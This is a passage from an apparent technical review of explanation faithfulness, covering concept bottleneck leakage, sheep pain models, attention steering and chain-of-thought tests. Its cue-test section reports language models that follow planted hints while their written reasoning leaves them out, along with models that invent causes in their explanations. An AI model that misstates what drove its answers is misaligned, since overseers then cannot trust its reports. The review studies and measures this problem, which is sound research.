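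| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Classes, trained classifier | Classes, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, even where the correct rule did little better than guessing (about 3%). It had learned to use the scores as a code rather than as concepts. In the Grounding DINO row, 85% of concepts were right but only 4% of classes. That model often failed to detect the concepts in these pictures, but most concepts are absent from any one picture, so scores that nearly always indicate "absent" would still be right most of the time.

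Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out during training, but systematic errors don't. If a vision-language model labels every stretch of water "boat", the bottleneck learns to score water as boats. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation of the three models, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet its bottleneck did worst under the correct rule. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the errors also matters, so the correlation alone can't rank labelling models.

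Their other measure, which needs no concept labels for the task, seems more useful in practice. It trains a classifier to tell the images used for learning concepts from the task's images. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the concepts should carry over. On the synthetic data, the measure correlated above 0.9 with the real errors.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its scores recover the true concepts. This is not quite the same as being faithful to the decision, because a final classifier could ignore an accurate score. But an explanation that cites "red" can hardly be faithful if the score for "red" measures something else.

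### Training against leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to ordinary training, which requires each concept to be predictable from its own part of the network's internal representation but allows that part to contain other information. Their "minimal" bottleneck adds a prediction in the opposite direction, from the concept back to the representation. In the spurs example, the best prediction of the score from "present" is 0.65 in every case, so penalizing the mismatch would push both 0.61 and 0.69 towards 0.65 and remove the difference that separated the two classes.

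Moreau and colleagues instead penalise task leakage directly. Their f-CBM, which processes images together with text, is trained jointly with an extra loss, the squared difference between how much information a score and its concept label each carry about the label *y*, scaled by *H*(*y*). They also replace the usual linear final layer with one that adds up a learned curve for each concept. These curves can represent cases such as a disease that is most likely at a middling value of some concept. Because a linear layer can't represent such cases, joint training may compensate by distorting the score.

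They compared f-CBM with three other bottlenecks on news articles from four categories and birds from 15 species. Label-free and CT-CBM are earlier methods, both trained jointly. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | News: accuracy | News: task leakage | Birds: accuracy | Birds: task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5 | – | 91.3 | – |
| Independent | 97.3 | 0.027 | 66.2 | 0.032 |
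| Label-free | 98.1 | 0.388 | 69.8 | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3 | 0.377 | 70.2 | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7 | 0.005 | 79.3 | 0.026 |

On the news data, f-CBM nearly eliminated measured leakage and lost less than a point of accuracy. On the bird data, it was the most accurate bottleneck model but was 12 points less accurate than the network without a bottleneck. With a larger version of the underlying network, its leakage on the bird data was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for independent training.

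Low leakage is partly to be expected when a model is trained to reduce the same measure used to evaluate it. Correcting the model's scores provides a more independent test. As Moreau and colleagues replaced more scores with their reference values on news data, only f-CBM kept improving, while CT-CBM got worse.

Those reference values were machine-generated, though. For the news data, a language model wrote the list of 195 concepts, and two other models scored each image and text by its similarity to each concept. Suppose the machine's score for "athletic performance" is higher on food articles than on music articles for no good reason. The leakage formula subtracts whatever the reference value reveals about the category, so f-CBM can reproduce this flaw without any measured leakage. The experiment shows that f-CBM's scores contain little information beyond what is in the machine's labels,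 but those labels may contain information that the concept names don't describe.

### The case for keeping some leakage

All these remedies are based on the assumption that leakage is a fault. The opposing argument is that leakage can supply information missing from the concept list, which is seldom complete. In the clothing data that Kalampalikis and colleagues use, an item described only as a "top" could be a T-shirt, a pullover or a shirt. A strict bottleneck cannot distinguish between them, although the picture clearly shows which it is.

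Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a useful model needs access to the missing information, and that leakage can supply it harmlessly. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the representation to retain everything in the image that bears on the label and that the named concepts miss. Localisation requires the model's information about each named concept to be stored in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. Storing extra information in values like the 0.61 and 0.69 in the earlier example fails badly in practice because a correction overwrites the only place that held it.

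To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that sets every named concept to its true value during training and penalises any remaining error in the predicted label. This encourages the final classifier to read named concepts from their own scores and to use the rest of the representation only for information those concepts leave out. The argument that this produces localisation rests on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions.

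He tested the idea on birds with just 22 named concepts. He compared an independent bottleneck, which had only the 22 concept scores, with a hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers. The hybrid was 73.3% accurate and the independent one 47.6%, though they predicted the concepts almost equally well. Corrections improved the hybrid too. Without the extra loss, some leaky models barely responded to corrections.

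Espinosa Zarlenga then examined whether the hybrid used the named concepts in the same way as the independent model. For each species, he listed the five largest weights in each model's final classifier. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random seeds (4.45). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that critics who call leaky models less interpretable haven't specified how they measure interpretability.

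A report of 22 concept scores is not fully faithful, because it leaves out something that raises accuracy by 26 points. The overlap of the largest weights doesn't show how much the output depends on the rest, since 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list can't offer more, because it explains its decisions with the same 22 concepts and makes many more mistakes.

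That is a fair defence of the model, provided users learn roughly how partial the explanation is. Someone could measure this by replacing the unnamed numbers with those from other images and recording how often the predicted species changed. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much predictions depend on such a side channel, and they train their model to favour the concepts. A model with unnamed numbers is harder to defend on safety, because those numbers can carry a corner marker as easily as the shape of a beak. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this concern as legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. Such a model still doesn't suit anyone who chose a bottleneck to keep the marker out.

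### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

The extra loss trains the model for the case in which somebody corrects every concept, but a radiologist with dozens of scores to check will correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*.

Partial corrections can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose a model computes the grade of arthritis as 1 + spurs + narrowing, where each concept is 0 or 1. A patient has spurs but no narrowing, so the true grade is 2. The model predicts 0 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, and the two errors cancel to give the right grade. If the radiologist corrects only the spurs, the grade rises to 3 and returns to 2 only when she also corrects the narrowing.

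When the compensating number has no name, correcting every named concept can't fix the error. Suppose the model had learned an unnamed number that is 1 whenever it tends to miss spurs, and uses it in place of narrowing. Correcting the value for spurs again raises the grade to 3, and the radiologist has no other named concept to correct.

Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a model's concepts can increase its error even when the conditions for benign leakage are met. In the cases they construct, localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and the corrections increase the error by any chosen amount. The two conditions describe what information the representation contains, but they don't restrict how the final classifier responds to a combination of corrected scores and unnamed numbers that never occurred together in training. The proof doesn't show that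 such models are common.

To see how common harm is, they built 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid bottlenecks on each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Harm means that the average loss on the label is higher than before any correction. The loss that trains for full correction turned an average harm of 0.0198 at the end of the sequence into a small benefit of 0.0019. Before full correction, however, 91.2% of the sequences passed through at least one state with a higher average loss than with no correction.

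They address this by adding a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst harm along a sequence from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept list left more of the label unexplained.

The percentages overstate the problem, because a sequence counts as harmful however small the increase in loss, and most of the increases were small. But the loss is an average over many images, so a correction that counts as safe may still make the answer wrong for some of them. The corrections were also made in random order, whereas a radiologist would probably start with the scores that look most obviously wrong. Verghese and colleagues leave open whether that order is safer.

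## Attention and bottleneck compared on one clinical scale

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán built an attention model and a concept bottleneck to recognise pain in sheep from photographs of their faces. Both models use the vocabulary of the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale, which trained assessors use to score the eyes, ears and nose.

### The images and their labels

The dataset has 484 close-up photographs, of which 334 are labelled no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain. The annotations give the state of each visible eye, ear and nose, such as "ear rotated", and the scale assigns each state a level from 0 to 2. Each image's label is the highest level among its regions. "Pain" here therefore means the worst sign an annotator recorded on the face, not an independent measurement of what the animal felt.

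A program that always answers "no pain" is right for 69% of the images. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore rely mainly on Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives that program 0 and a perfect model 1. If chance alone would produce agreement on 59% of the images, an accuracy of 80.4% gives a kappa of about 0.52. They divided the images into five parts, tested each model on one part at a time after training it on others, and averaged the results.

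### Attention over twelve written phrases

In the first model, an image network converts each facial region into an appearance vector *h*. The region then attends to the four phrases for its type, and a fixed rule blocks the other eight. If *tₖ* is the text vector of phrase *k*, *αₖ* its attention weight and *W* a learned matrix, the attention layer computes

*u* = Σ*αₖWtₖ*,

and the model adds the result to the appearance vector through a gate:

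*z* = *h* + *γu*.

The model computes the gate *γ*, which lies between 0 and 1, from *h* and *u*. It then passes information between the regions once and averages them, and a linear classifier turns the average into a logit for each pain level.

By the usual signs, this model used the clinical phrases. Its attention map linked ears to ear phrases and eyes to eye phrases. Training could have closed the gate if the phrases were useless, but the gate averaged 0.411. The model also came with fluent sentences that named clinical cues.

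None of these signs involves changing a phrase and recording the effect. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán did that by removing one phrase from one region's attention and running the model again:

effect of phrase *k* = *ℓ*(all four phrases) − *ℓ*(without phrase *k*),

where *ℓ* is the logit of the pain level that the full model predicts. A positive effect means that the phrase supported the prediction. As noted earlier, the effects were about 0.0001, enough to move a probability by at most 0.0025 percentage points.

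The attention weights partly explain this result. The fixed rule produced the order in the map. Within each region, the weights were close to 0.25 on each of the four phrases, so *u* was roughly the average of the phrases and hardly varied between images.

With nearly equal weights, deleting a phrase is also a mild intervention, because it only replaces an average of four phrases with an average of three. But a stronger intervention would probably have done little either. Starting from equal weights, putting all the attention on one phrase moves *u* three times as far as deleting that phrase, in the opposite direction. If the rest of the network responds roughly in proportion, even exclusive attention to "ears rotated backward" would change the logit by only about 0.0003. Evenly spread attention was therefore only part of the model's problem.

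The underlying cause is that the model can predict pain from the appearance vector alone, even when the gate is open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ear's appearance adds 3 to the logit for moderate pain if the ear is rotated and subtracts 3 if it is flat. The phrases would add 2 for every sheep if the gate were fully open. With the gate at 0.41, they add 0.82, and the classifier can cancel this by lowering its constant term by 0.82. The gate can then stay open without affecting the predictions, although the phrases carry no information about the animal.

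Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán report that each region's top phrase matched the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 regions (32.6%). Their abstract defines the top phrase as the one with the most attention, but their results section defines it as the one with the largest effect. They call the match rate worse than chance, but chance isn't 50% here because one phrase in each set describes a relaxed region and the other three describe signs of pain. If the model predicted "no pain" for 69% of the regions, a phrase picked at random would match about 40% of the time, and 28 out of 86 is not clearly below that. The match rate is therefore much weaker evidence than the deletion result.

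### Why retraining is weaker evidence than deletion

Researchers often test a component by retraining the model without it. The table gives the results for the first model, with the standard deviation across the five test parts.

| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.578 ± 0.084 |
| Without attention to phrases | 0.595 ± 0.068 |
| Without exchange between regions | 0.628 ± 0.070 |
| Without either | 0.609 ± 0.046 |

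Removing the phrases raised kappa by 0.017 when the regions exchanged information and lowered it by 0.019 when they didn't. Both differences are well within the variation between test parts. (The text of the paper describes the first removal as a loss of 0.010, which conflicts with its own table.)

These figures are equally compatible with phrases that do nothing and with phrases that the full model uses but a retrained model can replace with evidence from the image. Deleting a phrase from the finished model distinguishes the two cases and takes only twelve extra runs per image.

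### A bottleneck of eight states

The second model has no appearance vector to fall back on. It scores each region against the phrases for its possible states: flat, rotated or flipped for ears, open or partly closed for eyes, and three shapes for the nose. The score for state *m* is

*pₘ* = exp(*τ* cos(*q*, *tₘ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*τ* cos(*q*, *tⱼ*)),

where *q* is the region's vector after a learned conversion into the space of the text vectors, the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and *τ* is a learned constant. The sum covers only the states of that region type, so the scores for one ear add up to one.

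For the whole face, the model takes the highest score for each state. If one ear scores 0.08 for "rotated" and the other scores 0.70, the face gets 0.70, whereas averaging would lower the score to 0.39. The linear classifier receives only the eight resulting numbers. Training minimises the sum of the errors in the pain label and the annotated states, weighted equally.

| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
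|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | 0.609 ± 0.046 | 83.1% |
| Attention to phrases | 0.578 ± 0.084 | 81.4% |
| Bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.4% |

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán interpret the gaps of 0.054 and 0.085 in kappa as the agreement lost by making the decision depend on the explanation. They don't claim that any single difference is significant, and the ranges overlap, so the size of the loss is uncertain. All the models used the same five parts of the data, so comparing them part by part would be more informative than comparing averages, but the paper doesn't report those figures. Only 24 images show severe pain, about five per part, which is too few to support any conclusion about it. The study is a preprint based on one dataset.

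The bottleneck's lower kappa comes from inaccurate scores for the annotated states or poor use of those scores, not from gaps in the vocabulary. The pain label is the highest level among the annotated states, so a linear classifier given perfect scores for them could label every image correctly. In the bird and clothing datasets of the previous section, by contrast, the concept list left out information that the model needed.

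### Where the names are right

The bottleneck has lower concept accuracy than the program that always names the most common state (80.1% against 86.9%), but higher balanced recall (0.563 against 0.429). Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán attribute this to a trade-off in which the model loses a little accuracy on common states but detects the rare ones that indicate pain. Their figures for individual states, combined by region, suggest a different explanation.

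| Region | Annotated regions | Always the commonest state | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Eyes | 733 | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Nose | 332 | 89.2% | 25.6% |
| All | 1,941 | 86.9% | 80.1% |

For ears and eyes, the bottleneck also beats the constant program on plain accuracy. The whole deficit comes from the nose. A single figure for concept accuracy therefore understates accuracy on ears and eyes and hides how bad it is on the nose.

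On this scale, a relaxed nose forms a shallow U and the tensest nose forms an extended V. Only one nose in the dataset has the extended V. Among the first twelve test images, the bottleneck classified six of the eleven visible noses as an extended V. Annotators had marked all six as relaxed, and the model predicted no pain for all six sheep. The extended-V score raised the logit for "no pain" each time, by between 0.25 and 0.37.

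One of those sheep was free of pain, and the model classified it correctly, but its explanation described a strongly tense nose, the worst nose state on the scale. The explanation correctly identified which score had moved the logit but misdescribed the nose. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán identify this as leakage, meaning that the score had come to reflect some visual cue associated with pain-free sheep. Because the explanation names the nose state, a stockperson could notice the error by looking at the nose, whereas a table of pain accuracy would not reveal it.

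The learned weights show the same split between regions. Among the ear states, "flat" has the highest weight for no pain, "rotated" for moderate pain and "flipped" for severe pain. The eye weights are also in the correct order. For the nose, however, "extended V" has the largest positive weight in the table, +0.619, and it counts towards no pain. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán find the correct order for ears and eyes encouraging because they never told the model which states were more severe. But the model got this information indirectly, because the pain label is computed from those severity levels. The order is still evidence that the ear and eye scores track their states.

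### Does a region's score describe that region?

Each region receives information from the rest of the face before the bottleneck scores it. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained versions without this exchange and versions with three rounds of it.

| Rounds of exchange | Kappa | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.446 ± 0.091 | 91.1% |
| 1 | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 0.412 ± 0.167 | 91.3% |

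They argue that exchange helps with judging pain, which depends on the whole face, but blurs the description of each part. They recommend the version without exchange to anyone who needs a justification for each region. The last row doesn't fit this account, because three rounds mix the regions more thoroughly than one and should blur the descriptions further.

The nose may explain more of the pattern. To reach 91.1% overall, a model must name at least 48% of the noses correctly, even if it gets every ear and eye right. The version with one round names only 25.6% of them correctly. Pain agreement was thus highest in the version that misnamed the most noses, as would happen if it were using its nose scores to carry information about the rest of the face. This is only a guess, because the differences in kappa are no larger than the variation between test parts, and it doesn't explain why three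 rounds didn't lead to the same misuse.

The paper does not report covering the ears to see whether the nose score changes, which would test the guess directly. It also does not report overwriting the nose score with the annotated state, which would then show how much the misnaming improves the pain prediction.

### The same bottleneck without concept labels

In the most informative experiment, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán kept the bottleneck and its text vectors but trained it on the pain labels alone. Kappa was 0.528, almost the same as before, but concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%. Picking one of a region's states at random would be right more than a third of the time, so the names were often reversed rather than just uninformative.

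The pain labels do not prevent such a reversal. If a model gives open eyes a high score for "partly closed" and partly closed eyes a high score for "open", the final classifier can swap the two weights and still make the same predictions.

The text vectors don't prevent this mislabelling either, although Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán introduce them to keep the scores tied to the meaning of the words. The vectors are fixed, but the conversion used to compare a region with them is learned, so training can match an open eye to the phrase for a closed one. In this experiment, the right names came only from the annotated states.

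The logit depends on the scores in both the labelled and the unlabelled bottleneck, so overwriting them wouldn't expose the problem. The unlabelled version would pass the kind of test that the attention model failed, and only comparing its scores with the annotations shows that it fails.

### Written descriptors in other systems

Researchers seem to seldom test single phrases this way, and the sheep attention model would have scored highly on some common measures. *RAD* (2025), a system that combines clinical data with written guidelines, measures adherence to a guideline by adding up the attention on the indicators the guideline mentions. In the sheep model, the fixed rule lets an ear attend only to ear phrases, so its attention on them always adds up to 100%.

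Fluent wording is no better a guide. In *Reading the Mask* (2026), a language model turns BI-RADS descriptors of breast MRI scans into sentences. The model scored a perfect 1.000 on the paper's measure of faithfulness even after the researchers randomly shuffled the descriptor values. The measure compares each sentence with the descriptors the model received, so a sentence that accurately repeats false descriptors still gets a perfect score.

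*DCG-Net* (Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design to the sheep model: written phrases such as "scale: present" and patches of a skin image attend to each other. Removing the component that builds the phrase vectors substantially lowered the model's concept scores. *MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026) uses written descriptors only as training targets for the image features, and leaving those targets out lowered average F1 by 1.4 points, from 87.0%. Both tests removed a whole component, so they don't show whether a diagnosis of melanoma depends on the phrase about an irregular border.

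Two studies changed the text itself. In *XCoOp*, Bie, Luo and colleagues (2024) classify skin images by comparing them with learned prompts, which they train to resemble written clinical descriptions. On a dataset of 1,011 images of moles, they replaced the descriptions with random words, general statements or versions with some clinical concepts changed. Performance fell, and they concluded that the clinical knowledge faithfully explains the model's decisions. But the descriptions are used only in the training objective, so the experiment shows that their content affects what the model learns, not which phrase a given diagnosis depends on.

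Even the effect on learning is uncertain. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found that in general image classification with CLIP, giving each class a random set of descriptors could work as well as or better than using the descriptors written for it.

*GRAPE* (2026) ran a similar control on chest X-rays. The system learned to locate a new finding from a few examples, starting either from the text vector of its name or from a random vector. For active tuberculosis, the random vector did better after five examples, with a hit rate of 0.108 against 0.069, and the text vector did better after twenty. Pointing at random would score 0.063 on active tuberculosis, so the differences there are small. For another finding, the text vector did better throughout. The hit rate measures agreement with the annotations, so it doesn't show whether the diagnosis relies on the words.

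## Steering language models and the explanations they write

People can also steer a trained language model while it runs, without retraining it or adding a bottleneck. Some methods increase the model's attention to text the user has marked. Others alter its internal activations to try to make its written explanations more complete.

### Raising attention to marked text

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, an early method of the first kind. Unlike attention supervision during training, it leaves the model's parameters as they are. In a few chosen attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token (a word or part of a word) by a small constant *α*, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to one:

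new weight = *aⱼ*/*C* for marked tokens, *αaⱼ*/*C* for unmarked tokens,

where *aⱼ* is the original weight of token *j* and *C* is the sum of the weights before rescaling. Zhang and colleagues set *α* to 0.01.

CounterFact, a dataset that tests whether a model follows new information in its prompt, has an example about the actress Danielle Darrieux. The prompt states that her mother tongue was previously French and is currently English, and ends with an unfinished sentence about her native language. The user marks the sentence about English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the model predicts the next word, one of the chosen heads puts 0.20 of its attention on the marked sentence, including 0.05 on "English", and 0.80 on everything else, including 0.15 on "French". PASTA shrinks the 0.80 to 0.008, so *C* is 0.208. After rescaling, the marked sentence has 96% of the attention, "English"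 has 24% and "French" has less than 1%. The head mixes the tokens' contents in these proportions, and the later layers run as usual. If the steering works, the model completes the sentence with "English".

Steering every attention head works less well than steering a selected subset. Zhang and colleagues therefore steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on every task.

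Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, developed a faster method called SEKA. PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient implementations of attention never store. SEKA instead edits the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model computes any weights. In its simplest form, the edit is

*k*′ = *k* + *gPk*,

where *k* is the original key, *P* is a matrix that picks out the part of the key associated with relevance and *g* sets the strength. With *g* = 1, that part doubles and the rest of the key stays the same. (The full method adds the average of two such terms.)

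To find directions in the keys that vary with relevance, Li and colleagues pair a sentence with a question it answers and then with one it doesn't. For example, a sentence about a portfolio manager follows either a question about the manager's investments or one about a climate model. They steer only the heads whose keys differ enough between the two versions.

In the Darrieux prompt, suppose the score for "French" is 2.0 and the score for "English" is 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from the relevant part of its key. Between these two words, "English" gets 38% of the attention. SEKA with *g* = 1 doubles the 1.0, which raises the score to 2.5 and the share of "English" to 62%. The edit doesn't guarantee an increase, because if the relevant part had lowered the score, doubling it would lower the score further.

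### What the evaluations measured

Both studies measured the models' outputs. On CounterFact, the main score is the percentage of prompts where the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one. For LLaMA-7B, PASTA raised this score from 58.5% to 98.8%, even though this task was not used to choose the heads. Li and colleagues tested newer models and also tried SEKA with random directions in place of the learned ones.

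| Model | No steering | PASTA | SEKA | SEKA, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

On the two Qwen models, random directions produced more than 90% of SEKA's gain, so most of the gain on those models doesn't depend on finding directions that represent relevance. On Gemma3-12B, the learned directions were clearly necessary. SEKA also adds only 0.03 seconds per long prompt, compared with 1.03 seconds for PASTA.

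Giving the marked text more influence doesn't always improve the answer. When Zhang and colleagues marked an instruction to state a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, the share of the model GPT-J's outputs that were valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found a similar gap without changing the models' internals. Writing the relevant words in capitals and the rest in lower case drew attention to those words in every tested model that doesn't reason at length before answering, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In models that also accept images, capitals in the prompt mostly moved attention from the image to the text, which would be a problem if the capitalized words named a lesion in the image.

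### Why a changed answer doesn't validate an explanation

If steering changes the answer from "French" to "English", the marked sentence can influence the output, at least with the altered weights. This is evidence that the steered model relies on the sentence, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model used it.

A written explanation is additional output, and neither method ensures that it gives the actual cause of the answer. For example, the steered model might answer "English" because of the marked sentence, but then write that it chose "English" because Darrieux grew up in London, a detail it invented.

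Even an explanation that cites the marked sentence may be unfaithful. If the steering stays on while the model writes the explanation, it makes the sentence more prominent there too, so the model might cite the sentence even for an answer it would have given without it. To test for this, a researcher could delete the marked sentence, compare the answers, and check whether the explanation cites the sentence mainly when deleting it changes the answer.

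### The cue test

The cue test applies this comparison to influences that researchers plant themselves. They add a hint to a question, usually one that points to a wrong answer, then check whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether its written reasoning mentions it. For example, the prompt for a chemistry question might say that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model picks C and its reasoning discusses only the chemistry, the explanation has probably left out part of the reason for that answer.

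*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used this test to see whether steering makes models mention hints more often in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers collected chains of thought that mentioned the hint and others that didn't, averaged the model's internal activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. They added this vector to the activations at one layer each time the model generated a token.

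They recorded three rates. Cue use is the share of answers that match the hinted option. Acknowledgment is the share of chains of thought that mention the hint. Hidden use is the share of answers matching the hinted option whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint. If 40 of 100 answers match the hinted option and the reasoning for 10 of those 40 doesn't mention the hint, cue use is 40% and hidden use is 25%. The table gives the rates in percent before and after steering. The rows for GPQA (difficult science questions) pool four kinds of hint, and the row for MMLU (questions on many subjects) uses only the professor hint.

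| Model and questions | Cue use | Acknowledgment | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA | 63 → 64 | 52 → 51 | 39 → 40 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA | 41 → 41 | 47 → 48 | 46 → 41 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA | 71 → 70 | 47 → 54 | 48 → 42 |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU | 32 → 35 | 62 → 89 | 31 → 5 |

Cue use hardly moved, so steering didn't work by making the models more susceptible to hints. Hidden use fell in two of the three models, but the drop was small on GPQA and large only for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU.

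The effect of steering on MMLU is less specific than the drop from 31% to 5% suggests. After steering, 89% of chains of thought mentioned the hint. About 33 of those 89 percentage points come from answers that followed the hint, since 35% of answers followed it and 95% of those mentioned it. The other 56 points come from chains of thought that mentioned the hint but ended in a different answer. Among answers that didn't follow the hint, the share that mentioned it rose from roughly 59% to 86%. Many of these mentions may be accurate, since a model can mention the professor's view and reject it. But the increase suggests that the vector makes the model mention hints in general, not just the ones that swayed it.

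A model can also choose the hinted option without using the hint. Without hints, Gemma-3 12B gets 66% of the GPQA questions wrong. If its errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the hinted one 22% of the time. Up to about three in ten of its apparent uses of the hint could therefore be answers it would have given anyway. In those cases, an explanation that omits the hint would be correct. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such cases are rare because the hinted option accounts for 76% to 87% of all errors.

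### How far the steering generalises

A vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on another kind as one built for that kind, and the same was true across sets of questions. Four methods of building the vector also gave similar results, raising acknowledgment on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. One of them used a training target that never mentioned a specific hint.

Whether steering worked depended on the model and the questions. Only the largest model improved reliably, and its gain in acknowledgment was 26 points on MMLU but only 7 on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each combination of model, questions and hint, so part of that difference may come from the layer. A single language model judged every chain of thought, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Steering also made 2% to 3% more of the outputs incoherent or repetitive.

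Nguyen and colleagues caution that mentioning a hint doesn't establish faithfulness in the sense of Jacovi and Goldberg. The test covers only one planted influence, so an explanation could mention the professor's opinion and still misrepresent the rest of the model's reasoning.

The reasoning a model writes might have no effect on its answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into the reasoning of Qwen3-4B while it judged whether requests were safe. They tracked an internal direction that distinguishes safe from unsafe requests. The flawed steps caused a shift that soon faded in easy cases but lasted in hard ones. They had defined hard cases as those where flawed steps made the model's answers worse, so some lasting internal effect is unsurprising. Still, the same model's answers can depend on its written reasoning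 for some requests and hardly at all for others.

### Comparing explanations with internal representations

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) looks inside a model for the content of the explanation it writes after answering. One of the paper's tasks needs two steps of reasoning, such as identifying Ingmar Bergman as the director of the film *Persona* and then naming his home country, Sweden.

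A second language model extracts the intermediate name from the explanation. Another tool then translates the first model's internal states into words, at the positions where earlier research found that models work out the intermediate step. If the explanation mentions Ingmar Bergman, NeuroFaith counts it as faithful when his name appears in at least one translation. If his name appears in none of them, the first model may have linked *Persona* to Sweden directly and added Bergman afterwards.

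On this task, NeuroFaith rated as faithful 68.8% of the explanations that Gemma-2 27B, the largest model, gave for its correct answers, and 48.4% of those from the 2B version. Across four models, the true intermediate name was detectable inside the model for only 48% to 65% of correct answers, which suggests that models often reach the answer another way. But a name can be present internally without affecting the answer, so this version of the test shows that the explanation is consistent with the model's internal states, not that the answer relied on the name.

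The version for classifying texts does intervene, gradually removing a concept's direction from the model's internal states and measuring the change in the predicted probability. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that matter to the prediction. The printed formula counts a concept when removing it raises the probability, which is presumably a sign error. On news articles, the scores for correct predictions ranged from 54.6% to 96.0%, and the largest model didn't have the highest score.

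Bhan and colleagues then built a steering vector from explanations that NeuroFaith had rated faithful and unfaithful. When they tested it on the two-step questions with three Gemma-2 models, it made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. A vector that other researchers had built to reduce false statements changed nearly as many, 8.5% to 10.0%, so the effect isn't specific to faithfulness.

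These percentages count only improvements. Among Gemma-2 27B's correct answers, 31.2% of the explanations were unfaithful. Converting 10.9% of those raises the share of faithful explanations by 3.4 percentage points, but making 5% of the already faithful explanations unfaithful would cancel that gain. Steering caused similar losses in one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3 12B, where 22% of the chains of thought began to mention the hint and 16% stopped mentioning it, for a net gain of 6 points. NeuroFaith supplied both the examples for the vector and the final scores, so an independent test, such as the cue test, would make its result more convincing.

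### Medical models that name what they see

A prompt can ask a vision-language model to name clinical features in an image before giving a diagnosis. Suppose the model describes a mole as having an irregular border and then diagnoses melanoma. A direct test would smooth the border in the image, change nothing else and ask again. If the model still diagnoses melanoma, the border may not have mattered, or other signs may have been enough. If the diagnosis changes but the model still describes an irregular border, the description is wrong about the image and can't explain the new diagnosis. Published medical studies that run this full test are hard to find, although several run parts of it.

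*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) applies "describe-then-decide" prompts to skin diseases. Without such a prompt, the medical model MedGemma mistook sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for a skin cancer and cited a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't in the image. Asking for a description first improved accuracy, but this doesn't establish that the named signs determine the diagnosis. The model may have examined the image more thoroughly, or writing more text may have helped it recall the diseases.

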